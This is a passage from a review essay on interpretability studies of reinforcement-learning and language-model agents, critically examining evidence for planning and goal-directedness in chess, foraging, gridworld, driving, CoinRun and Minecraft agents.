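The results on the general puzzles give this objection some support. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These rates imply that about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240, nearly half, were puzzles where the lens had shown no solution at any layer for steering to release. However, the lens counts only the top move, so the correct move may have been a close second in some of them. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles is also inconclusive, because the correct move probably needed a smaller boost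 there.

Other results favour release. The steering vector is the same for every position and every square, so it cannot specify a move, and the network has to pick out the right check or capture from information it already has. Fifty random directions improved the solve rate far less. The researchers also measured how closely each of 31 Stockfish terms tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Steering with terms that track these moves closely worked somewhat better, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than this relationship predicts.

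Steering at layer 2 towards moves that expose the opponent's king gave the most informative result. If steering had created new solutions, the correct move should have become more probable in the middle layers. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the readings in those layers stayed close to normal, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. Steering seems to act mainly by weakening the last step, although a general bias towards forcing moves could also take effect in the final layer. A more direct test would steer the network while removing the look-ahead entries. If steering releases solutions found by look-ahead, it should recover many fewer puzzles with those entries removed than with other entries removed.

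There is therefore good evidence that a preference for safety displaces correct moves, but the 71.7% figure does not measure how many solutions look-ahead had found. The only independent evidence is a similar case in a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position where the network gave 28.8% to an immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced this preference to features that gave too much weight to defence.

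### What the final layer is good for

The last layer adds about 600 rating points in ordinary play, so removing it would weaken the network overall. To check whether training had rewarded the wrong moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle. The resulting training targets gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1%. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network seems to have applied a preference that is sensible in most games to positions where it fails.

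In actual games, the search usually corrects the error. This table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move, depending on how many positions it may search:

| Puzzles | Policy read from | 1 position | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Layer 14 | 0.0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Layer 14 | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | 100.0% |
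| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

### What selecting solved puzzles left unseen

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved. This was sensible, because there is no reason to expect a network that fails a puzzle to represent the best line, and a researcher does not know which other line to look for. But the filter also guaranteed that the look-ahead they studied agreed with the final move, so their data could show that look-ahead contributes to correct answers, but not how often the network's final move goes against it. The later study had about 37 forgotten puzzles for every 100 solved ones.

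The forgotten puzzles are a selected group too. They leave out positions where no layer ranks the correct move first, which is where look-ahead itself is most likely to fail. Both studies also excluded puzzles that the small network found easy, so neither measures how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, where many moves may not require it.

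## Combining behaviour and neural activity in one study

Researchers' findings about the inside of the chess network depended on which of its moves they studied. Neuroscientists have the same problem with animals, and some argue that nobody can interpret brain activity without first describing behaviour carefully. Simmons-Edler and colleagues apply this argument to reinforcement learning agents. Their foraging study shows that a combined analysis of behaviour and neural activity can start from detailed behavioural records and arrive at a claim about planning.

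### Why activations need an account of behaviour

When the mouse always takes the same route, its distance from the cheese changes in step with the time elapsed, so a probe cannot separate the two. Foraging agents pose the same problem. If a unit becomes more active as the agent walks back to a food patch, it might encode the distance to the patch, the time since the last meal or the agent's hunger. A researcher who has studied the agent's behaviour can look for moments when these variables are related differently, such as when the agent keeps getting hungrier while a predator chases it away from the patch.

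Behavioural records also help researchers decide which properties to probe for. And they can reveal parts of a computation that take place outside the network, as when the feedforward agent timed intervals by moving its gaze.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues credit the general argument to neuroscientists, including Krakauer and colleagues (2017) and Niv (2021). They add that most work linking neuroscience and AI compares internal representations, and that common similarity measures can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

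Behaviour alone can also be ambiguous. In a 2026 article on the same project, Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that an agent walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment using its memory, or following a simple heuristic. They therefore tried to give behavioural and neural analysis similar weight.

### A world built for foraging

Their environment, ForageWorld, is a modified version of the survival game Craftax. Each episode takes place in a new arena of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent starts at the centre. Cows provide food. They appear in patches, wander, and take a while to reappear after the agent eats them. Lakes never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they can see it. The agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it cannot move while asleep. An episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 100,000 timesteps, though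 few agents survive that long.

The reward at each timestep depends on four levels:

R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

The sign function is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The agent receives 0.5 when all four levels are above 5, half their maximum. Each level below 5 reduces the reward by 0.2. The paper describes the reward as positive only when all four levels are above the threshold, but the formula gives 0.1 when two are below. The agent gets no direct reward for exploring, remembering or travelling.

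The researchers trained the agent's 512-unit recurrent network with PPO for 3 billion timesteps. They also added an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective:

L = average of ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖²

Here pₜ is the agent's true position relative to its starting point and p̂ₜ is the network's prediction. The simulator supplies pₜ to compute the loss, but the agent never receives it as an input. To predict it, the network has to keep track of the agent's movements, which biologists call path integration. The researchers chose the weight of this loss, 0.025, by balancing the agent's performance against how well its activations encoded position, so good encoding of position was partly a design goal.

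### What the agents did

In a new arena, trained agents first walked in loops that started and ended near the centre, each in a new direction. Later they moved more directly between patches they had already found, but still explored somewhat. The researchers compare the loops by eye with the search paths of ants and bees, but simple rules for covering ground might also produce such loops.

They also segmented the paths with an algorithm that received no labels. It grouped moments by step size and turning angle over windows of seven timesteps, and found three kinds of movement: short-range, mid-range and long-range. Short-range movement mostly occurred near food, while mid-range movement often coincided with predators. The best predictors of a switch between kinds included the agent's food level, the presence of predators, the density of cows and the error in the agent's position estimate.

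Behaviour changed abruptly during training too. Early in training, agents stayed near the starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 iterations, they began to travel much farther and make tools more often. The reward curves only partly showed this change. But in the baseline settings, the researchers also pruned 90% of the network's weights at iteration 20,000, which might have affected the timing. They also trained unpruned agents, which would show whether the shift happens without pruning.

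### Which patch the agent returns to

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether an agent would choose a patch it had visited before. They fitted the regression to 7,978 observations from five agents, where each observation describes one such patch. They set the moment of choice at 50 timesteps before the agent ate at a patch.

| Property of the patch | Coefficient | Change in odds per unit |
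|---|---|---|
| Time since last visit | −0.598 | −45% |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 | +70% |
| Error in the agent's position estimate there | 0.095 | +10% |
| Predator encounters | −0.093 | −9% |
| Rate of eating there | −0.080 | −8% |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | −6% |
| Rate of drinking there | 0.007 | +1% (not significant) |

The researchers conclude that agents weigh several remembered factors when choosing a patch. One of their captions describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the coefficient has the opposite sign. The preference for patches with a larger position error may not be general, since it appeared only in some runs, according to the 2026 article.

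The two largest effects have simpler explanations. The regression leaves out the distance to the patch, and an agent that left a patch recently is usually still close to it, so even an agent that wandered at random would return more often to patches it had just left. A visit counts as a choice only if the agent eats, and an aimless agent is also more likely to eat where there are more cows. The right baseline would be the same regression fitted to an agent that moves at a similar speed but remembers no patches.

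The regression also explains little of the variation in choices. Its log-likelihood of −5,019.4 means that it assigned the actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

In *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, Berg (2025) found that related agents with a different type of recurrent network were less likely to revisit a patch after eating there, which is consistent with memory of depletion. The same objection applies if a visit counts only when the agent eats, because a depleted patch offers fewer chances to eat.

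### Decoding past and future positions

The researchers then tried to predict the agent's position at other times from its current recurrent state. For each interval of k timesteps, forwards or backwards, they fitted a linear probe to predict the agent's coordinates. They used ridge regression, the kind of penalised fit described earlier for predator distance, training on the first 75% of each episode and testing on the last 25%. The probes beat the baseline up to 50 to 100 timesteps into the past and future. Decoding improved as the agent trained, and a single probe worked across many arenas.

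Whether this is evidence of planning depends on the target and the baseline, and the paper describes the target in two ways. The methods section defines it as the displacement between the agent's present position and its position k steps away. The results section describes it as the agent's position relative to where it started. Predicting the second is a very different task, because a future position equals the present position plus a displacement, so a probe could predict it fairly well from the present position alone.

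The baseline is "average displacement per timestep", for which the paper gives no formula. It probably measures how far agents typically move in the interval, which is roughly the error from guessing that they stay where they are. Such a baseline uses the agent's current position but not its speed or heading.

Probes for egocentric coordinates stayed at chance, which adds to the doubt. The paper defines these coordinates as relative to the agent's body orientation in one passage and as relative to the agent in another. If the second definition is right, the probes could decode where the agent was but not where it would go from there.

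### How far velocity alone can predict

A mouse that always takes the same route has a predictable future without a plan, and so does an agent that merely tends to keep moving in the same direction. Take an agent that walks along a line at one cell per step and turns round with a probability of 2.5% at each step. It has no destination. The correlation between its velocity at one step and the next is r = 1 − 2 × 0.025 = 0.95, and over j steps the correlation is rʲ. If its present velocity is v, its expected displacement after k steps is

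v(r + r² + … + rᵏ) = v × r(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

With v = 1 and k = 50, this is 0.95 × (1 − 0.077) / 0.05, or about 17.5 cells. A probe that recovers only the direction of travel can therefore predict a substantial movement 50 steps ahead, even though the agent has no plan.

Such a probe also beats the guess that the agent stays put. These are the root-mean-square errors, in cells, on an unbounded line:

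| Steps ahead | Guess that the agent stays put | Forecast from velocity | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.3 | 30.7 | 13% |
| 100 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 6% |

The advantage is modest, but a large dataset could easily make it statistically significant. The same calculation applies to the past, which can also be decoded above baseline without a memory of the route.

The example does not show how much of the ForageWorld result comes from persistence. That depends on the agents' own value of r, which researchers could compute from the logged positions. The agents' future positions are also predictable because they spent about 26% of their time asleep, when they cannot move, and because an agent near the eastern edge of the arena is likely to be farther west later. A fair baseline would therefore need the agent's sleep state and visible surroundings as well as its current position and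 velocity.

### What disappeared with the auxiliary loss

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without the position-predicting loss, the accuracy of decoding position fell to chance. They conclude that PPO alone did not lead the network to encode the agent's position, and that this explains why these agents did worse in large arenas.

This finding weakens the case for planning. The agents without the loss moved in much the same way as the others and performed as well in small arenas. If the original probes had been decoding a plan that guided those movements, some trace of it should have remained in these agents. They may have had plans in a form that a linear probe could not decode, but in that case the probe does not measure whether an agent plans.

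The fall to chance in agents without the auxiliary loss also suggests that the probes' target was position relative to the origin, which these agents had no training to track, rather than displacement. The policy is computed from the recurrent state, so even these agents should have carried some information about their next movement. If movements persist, a probe for displacement should therefore still have done slightly better than chance. If the target was position, the successful probes probably relied heavily on the position information that the auxiliary loss had trained the network to encode.

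The drop in performance suggests that learning to track position helps in large arenas. However, an extra training objective can improve a network's learning in other ways, so a useful control would be to train agents to predict something unrelated to navigation.

The study included several other ablations. All of them changed the agent or the environment and then trained new agents, with learning curves averaged over five seeds:

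| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No recurrence | Much worse performance, with agents stuck in local loops |
| 64 recurrent units instead of 512 | Worse performance |
| 90% of recurrent weights removed | Similar reward, with position somewhat easier to decode |
| No position-predicting loss | Worse performance in large arenas only, and decoding at chance |
| Agent sees only the rows ahead | Faster early learning and earlier long-range exploration |
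| Agent cannot harm predators | Similar movement and survival |

The first row is good evidence that agents need memory to survive in ForageWorld. The last row suggests they mostly avoid predators rather than fight them. None of these experiments involved editing a trained agent's activations, so the study does not show that agents use the decoded future positions to choose their actions.

### Why the researchers read it as planning

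Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the decoding of future positions "a strong indicator of planning". They find it striking because training did not require the agent to predict its future or model its environment. They also see it as part of a larger pattern in which agents explore systematically, return to patches selectively and need memory to survive. They suggest that planning may come in degrees, so a small recurrent network could have a simple form of it without a world model.

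These are reasonable grounds for investigating further. But the agent was trained to track its present position, and the velocity example shows that a present state can predict a future one without any training objective for prediction. Also, according to the 2026 article, agents plan their revisits up to hundreds of timesteps ahead, but decoding beat the baseline only up to 50 to 100 timesteps ahead. Even if planning is defined as a matter of degree, showing that an agent plans still requires some evidence that it considers the consequences of alternative actions, as in the definition used for Sokoban.

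A study could compare pairs of moments at which an agent has the same position, heading and view but later goes to different patches. If a probe could tell the destinations apart before the paths diverged, the recurrent state would contain information about the destination that persistence could not explain. Researchers could then edit that information and see whether the agent went to the other patch. If it did, this would show that the agent uses a stored destination, though it might still have chosen it without comparing routes.

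The agent's errors provide another way to test whether it navigates by its position estimate. If it does, and the estimate is three cells too far east, the agent should arrive about three cells west of the patch it is heading for. The researchers logged both true and predicted positions, so they could check this without new experiments.

### Judging actions against the agent's own map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a different type of agent, a language model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal in gridworlds presented as text. The model wrote out some reasoning before each move. A wrong move might mean that the agent was not pursuing the goal, or that it was pursuing the goal with a faulty map. To distinguish these, the researchers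 decoded a map from the agent's activations and checked whether its moves were optimal on that map.

The behavioural tests came first and used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with different densities of walls. The agent made more mistakes on larger and denser grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent did not seem to depend on a particular layout.

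Useless objects did affect the agent. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. Comparing the agent's path length with the shortest route would not reveal its preference between these two routes, because both are optimal.

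The researchers made the maps from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. A probe with one hidden layer received these activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for 39.1%. The maps were blurred, with several neighbouring squares labelled as the agent or the goal, but the most probable location was on average less than two squares from the true one.

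Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many mistakes came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The true grid, however, explains the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map does, with an average of 86.9%. The rates in the paper also make it possible to work out how often only one of the two maps explains a move:

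| Grid size | Optimal on true grid | Optimal on decoded map | Only on decoded map | Only on true grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 12.8% | 13.1% |

If the agent acted on the decoded map, the last column should be close to zero. On large grids, about as many moves fit only the decoded map as fit only the true grid. Some of the differences between the maps are therefore probably errors by the probe.

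The 57.9% figure also needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal whenever the agent and goal are in different rows and columns, so many moves will look sensible even on an incorrect map. The researchers could shift the agent and goal from their true positions by the same distances as in the decoded map, but in random directions, and count how many of the agent's mistakes would look sensible on the resulting maps.

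To allow for blurred maps, they also considered the three, five or ten most probable locations for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then explained more moves than the true grid. But each extra location gives a move another chance to count as optimal, so this improvement is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random move would count as optimal under the same rule.

### Decoding the next ten moves

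Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. From activations after reasoning, their best decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning. For longer sequences, the decoder was more accurate before reasoning, when it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from a broader plan towards the next action.

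The baseline for these results is random guessing, which would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵). As in ForageWorld, this baseline ignores persistence. If each move repeated the previous one with a probability of 0.7, guessing the first move at random and repeating it four times would succeed 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴). The true rate of repetition depends on the grids, but a baseline that includes persistence could be much closer to 7.3% than to 0.1%.

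Unlike the ForageWorld study, this one included interventions. The researchers patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place and the optimal move was different. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. According to the main text, patching all layers at once changed the move only at the tokens that described the grid or those just before the answer. The maps came from other tokens, at the end of the prompt.

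The experiments therefore provide no evidence that the agent uses the decoded map. One possible reason is that the model can reread the grid's description while it reasons, so it does not have to rely on an imprecise summary. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established a causal link.

### Prediction errors and plans in driving

A driving agent's plan should depend on what it expects other vehicles to do. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2026) examined this link in three systems: a PPO agent, a system that learned to imitate human drivers, and SMART, which predicts the movements of several vehicles at once. The PPO agent drove well in simulation. After training on 10,000 scenes, it reached its goal in 98.9% of new scenes and collided with another vehicle in 2.3%.

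The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid, with squares 12.5 metres wide. Linear probes then predicted which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw input, which includes the car's own speed and the position of its goal. The table gives the gain in macro F1 over that baseline, for the largest training set used with each system:

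| System | Other vehicles, 1 s ahead | Other vehicles, 4 s ahead | Own car, 1 s ahead | Own car, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| PPO | 0.056 | −0.008 | 0.289 | 0.277 |

This is a stronger baseline than the one in ForageWorld, and the networks clearly make the agent's own future position easier to decode. A network could do this without comparing routes, by combining the agent's speed with the curve of the road to project its path along the lane. The gains were small for other vehicles, and at four seconds the probe on the PPO agent did no better than the one on the raw input.

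In a behavioural test, Jeon and colleagues found that the driving systems they studied left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals when they removed all the other vehicles, even though this should have made driving easier. The researchers suspect that the systems had come to rely on traffic as a cue, since human driving data contain few empty roads.

They also looked at what the probes showed before collisions. In the imitation system, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong only in the last second, which they consider too late to avoid a crash. The PPO agent showed a similar pattern in far fewer cases. But nearby vehicles may be easier to predict, and this analysis covered only episodes that ended in a collision. If the signal's lateness contributes to crashes, the signal should appear earlier in similar encounters where the car avoided a collision.

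The most direct evidence comes from interventions. The researchers added the probe's direction for a chosen future square to another vehicle's activations in an early layer, then used a probe on a later layer to see whether the car's own decoded plan changed. In some scenes the chosen square placed the other vehicle in the car's path, and in others it corrected a mistaken prediction.

| System | Plan changed when a vehicle was put in the way | Plan improved when a prediction was corrected |
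|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| PPO | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

These results suggest that information about other vehicles affects the car's decoded plan. The claim that correcting predictions leads to safer plans has less support, because it is based on 20 successes in 34 hand-labelled scenes. As a control, the researchers show a few examples with random squares instead of correct ones. Some random squares left the plan unchanged and others disrupted it, but the researchers give no overall success rate for this control.

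The outcome in every case was also the output of a second probe rather than the car's driving. The decoded plan might change while the steering stays the same. To test whether better predictions prevent crashes, the researchers would have to let the car keep driving with the edited activations and count the collisions.

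## How task complexity and experimental design change the conclusion

Researchers call many tasks complex, but the word covers four different properties. An experimenter can vary each one separately, even in the five-by-five gridworld:

| Property | Example in the gridworld | Effect on an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of training levels | Move the cheese or the walls in every episode | Separates goals that would otherwise predict the same behaviour |
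| Length of horizon | Make the mouse fetch several items in order | Gives the agent more reason to predict the effects of its actions, but makes causes harder to trace |
| Hidden information | Show only the squares next to the mouse | Forces the agent to use memory, which probes can then look for |
| Number of good strategies | Open or close routes | With one route, all successful agents behave alike. With many, a finding from one agent may not apply to another |

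A task can be complex in one of these ways and simple in the others. CoinRun has an almost unlimited supply of levels, but each is a short run to the right. Chess games are long, but both players can see the whole board.

### What a CoinRun network detects

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about two billion timesteps. Its network has five convolutional layers and no memory. It receives one small image at a time, with the agent's speed drawn in one corner.

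The researchers computed attribution maps for a hidden layer instead of the screen. If a is the third layer's activations and F(a) is the value estimate that the later layers compute from them, the attribution is

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

This method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and measures how much each one contributes to the value estimate along the way. The contributions sum to the total change in the estimate, F(a) − F(0). A second algorithm then condensed the layer's 32 channels into a few features. The researchers named each feature by looking at the image patches where it was most active, and found features for coins, buzzsaws and moving enemies.

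To test these names, they edited the next layer's weights so that it could no longer read a chosen feature. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

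Each edit mainly caused the predicted kind of failure, which is good evidence that the agent uses these features. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed at them in 32.20% of levels. But removing the buzzsaw feature had only about 39% of that effect, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

The coin feature is harder to interpret because the coin is always at the end of the level, usually near a long wall. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both methods give the same estimate whenever the coin and the wall appear together, so the size of the coin's attribution is a poor measure of its importance.

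### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found most of their interpretable features in the third layer, which locates objects. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, while its graphics and rules hardly vary. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network tends to develop interpretable features for an aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough during training. An agent trained on only a few levels can memorise them without learning features that apply more widely.

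To test the idea, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then independently rated how interpretable each agent's eight main features were. This table averages their results:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
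| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance gave no hint of these differences.

The trend is large, but Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven" and acknowledge problems with the measurement. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs of the value estimate, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The criteria may also have favoured the hypothesis, because raters marked down features that gave weight to background objects. The researchers suspected that one agent, which had memorised 100 levels, used the background to tell how close it was to the end. A person can understand that strategy, even though it isn't the expected one.

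No later study seems to have tested the hypothesis directly, and the related evidence is mixed. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) had already compared simulated robot arms trained with and without random changes to the scene's appearance. Agents trained with these changes coped better with new visual conditions. If they received no readings from their own joints, they also relied on fewer and more reliable visual cues, which fits the hypothesis. But they depended more on recurrence, and their representations were more entangled, meaning that activations for different categories of input overlapped more. Both differences could make an agent harder to analyse.

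*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that the gap between training and test performance shrank as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 10,000. In *Witness* (2026), however, a model's gains from reinforcement learning on fixed puzzle layouts carried over to unseen layouts with the same rules, and the researchers concluded that they should vary the rules rather than the layouts. The model could already solve some levels before this training, so it may have needed less variety than an agent that starts from random weights.

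A better test of the hypothesis would replace the ratings with interventions. Researchers could name each agent's features, predict which failures removing them would cause, and check whether the predictions were more accurate for agents trained on more levels. They would need to keep all other training conditions the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of language models built for study depends strongly on how researchers train them.

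### Varying the right thing

Variety in training levels helps an agent learn the intended goal only if it separates that goal from the alternatives. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, CoinRun agents trained on a pool of about 100 million levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, still learned to go to the end instead of to the coin. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. The results are averages over ten training seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

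A modest change in the coin's position produced agents that seek coins, whereas millions of different layouts had not. Researchers who each analysed only one of these two kinds of agent could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning produces coin-seeking agents.

### Longer horizons and hidden information

Longer episodes can also change the goal an agent learns. In the gridworld with apples, shields and monsters, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields during 200-step tests, even after destroying the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200 steps. The longer training episodes included periods without monsters, so in this case they also gave agents more varied experience.

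There is a theoretical reason to expect agents with long horizons to know more about their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that is given a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. They assume the agent's probability of achieving any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

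Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability P that moving up from a certain square succeeds. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two options, and its first action commits it to one of them. Under one option, at most k of its next 20 attempts to move up must succeed. Under the other, more than k must succeed. A competent agent usually chooses the more likely option. If it switches between options when k is about 16, P is about 16/20, or 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind can estimate P with an error of at most

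√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.60 for n = 2, 0.19 for n = 11 and 0.06 for n = 101. The policy of an agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about the environment. The paper also proves that nobody can extract such information from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although randomness makes the estimate less accurate. Neither result covers an agent with one fixed goal, such as the maze-solving mouse. The theorems also don't show that a network stores the probabilities in a form a probe could read, or that it uses them to plan.

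A task must hide some information from the agent for there to be any memory to study. Hilton and colleagues displayed the agent's speed on the screen so that a network without memory could play well. This simplified their analysis but ruled out any finding about memory. The lack of memory also caused some of the agent's failures, such as when an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw and the agent noticed it too late to avoid it.

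### How many strategies a task allows

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) used supervised learning to train 3,400 networks on four tasks, including tracking a position and comparing two numbers separated by a delay. When they made a task harder, for example by lengthening the delay, the networks' activity over time became more similar but their weights became more different. Harder tasks seem to leave fewer workable ways to process the information, but many sets of weights can still implement them.

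Training may find only some of the strategies that work. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner (2021) identified several types of solution to each task, partly by testing networks outside their training range. By contrast, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that standard training tends to find one typical solution to simple tasks, although others exist. If every trained agent uses the same strategy, the task may permit no other, or the training method may favour that one.

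### An agent in Minecraft

Minecraft is complex in all four ways. Each episode takes place in a new world, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and making advanced tools takes thousands of steps. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studies VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. Its developers trained it to imitate 70,000 hours of human play, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. It makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes and a diamond one in 2%.

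A successful run takes three to ten minutes, but VPT's attention covers only the last 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues found that VPT attended mostly to the last few frames and to certain earlier ones, such as the moment a block broke. They speculate that these key frames help VPT recognise which stage of the task it has reached. When they reset its memory at every timestep, it could barely chop one log and could not make anything. VPT therefore needs its memory, but the reset does not show that it needs those particular frames.

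In a behavioural test, Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and used invisible barriers to keep it still. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. They classify this as goal misgeneralization, but it could also be a perceptual error by an agent still pursuing the intended goal of collecting wood.

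Such tests took a lot of processor time because the world was so large. In another experiment, VPT received enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first attempt, it dropped the logs and went to look for trees. It did not do this again for more than 500 episodes. Each episode took about 15 minutes of processor time, so reproducing this one observation took over 125 hours.

Running 100 new episodes for every ablation would have taken more than 200,000 hours of processor time, so the VPT ablation study used a recording of 300 frames instead. It set each of 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in VPT's action probabilities. Single ablations had a noticeable effect only when VPT was already uncertain what to do. Like other tests on recordings, this one misses small effects that build up over an episode.

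Some researchers now use automated methods to handle this much data. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained to play Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and alliances. The researchers grouped features from sparse autoencoders into hypotheses about how behaviour changed during training.

### What small tasks can and cannot offer

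Small tasks are useful mainly because the experimenter knows the right answer and can run many trials. Brown and Young used small mazes to compare over 100 sequences of training tasks in more than 250 test environments. They found that goals an agent learned early could persist and influence the goals it learned later. A comparable study of VPT would require far more resources. The follow-up to the maze study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, also argues that examining one small environment in depth can yield useful insights, although it calls replication elsewhere the most important next step.

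The main risk of a small task is that it may not require the ability under study. If a maze has only one route to the cheese, an agent that can compare routes will behave just like one that can't. And if planning brings no extra reward, training does not favour it. Failing to find planning in such an agent is therefore weak evidence that the same network couldn't learn to plan in a more demanding task.

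### How a habit can look like planning

The two-step task, which researchers have used with people and adapted for animals, illustrates this problem. In each trial, the subject chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to state a with probability 0.7 and to state b with probability 0.3, and choosing B reverses these probabilities. The subject then makes a second choice, whose reward probability drifts between 0.25 and 0.75.

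The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose the subject chooses A, ends up in state b and receives a reward. A simple learner that repeats rewarded choices will tend to choose A again, whereas a planner will tend to switch to B, because B leads to state b more reliably.

Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated both strategies in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). The planner earned a reward in 55.7% of trials and the simple learner in 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random throughout. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found that planning did not improve performance on this task. An animal or agent that learns only from reward therefore has little reason to plan in this task.

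To make planning worthwhile, Akam and colleagues studied a reduced version of the task. The usual transition has a probability of 0.8, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap from time to time. The planner earned a reward in 64.9% of trials and the simple learner in 59.4%.

But the new version also rewards a habit that looks like planning. The habit is to choose A after a reward in state a or no reward in state b, and B otherwise. This table shows which choice each strategy favours after choosing A:

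| What happened after choosing A | Simple learner | Planner | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, reward | A | A | A |
| State b, reward | A | B | B |
| State a, no reward | B | B | B |
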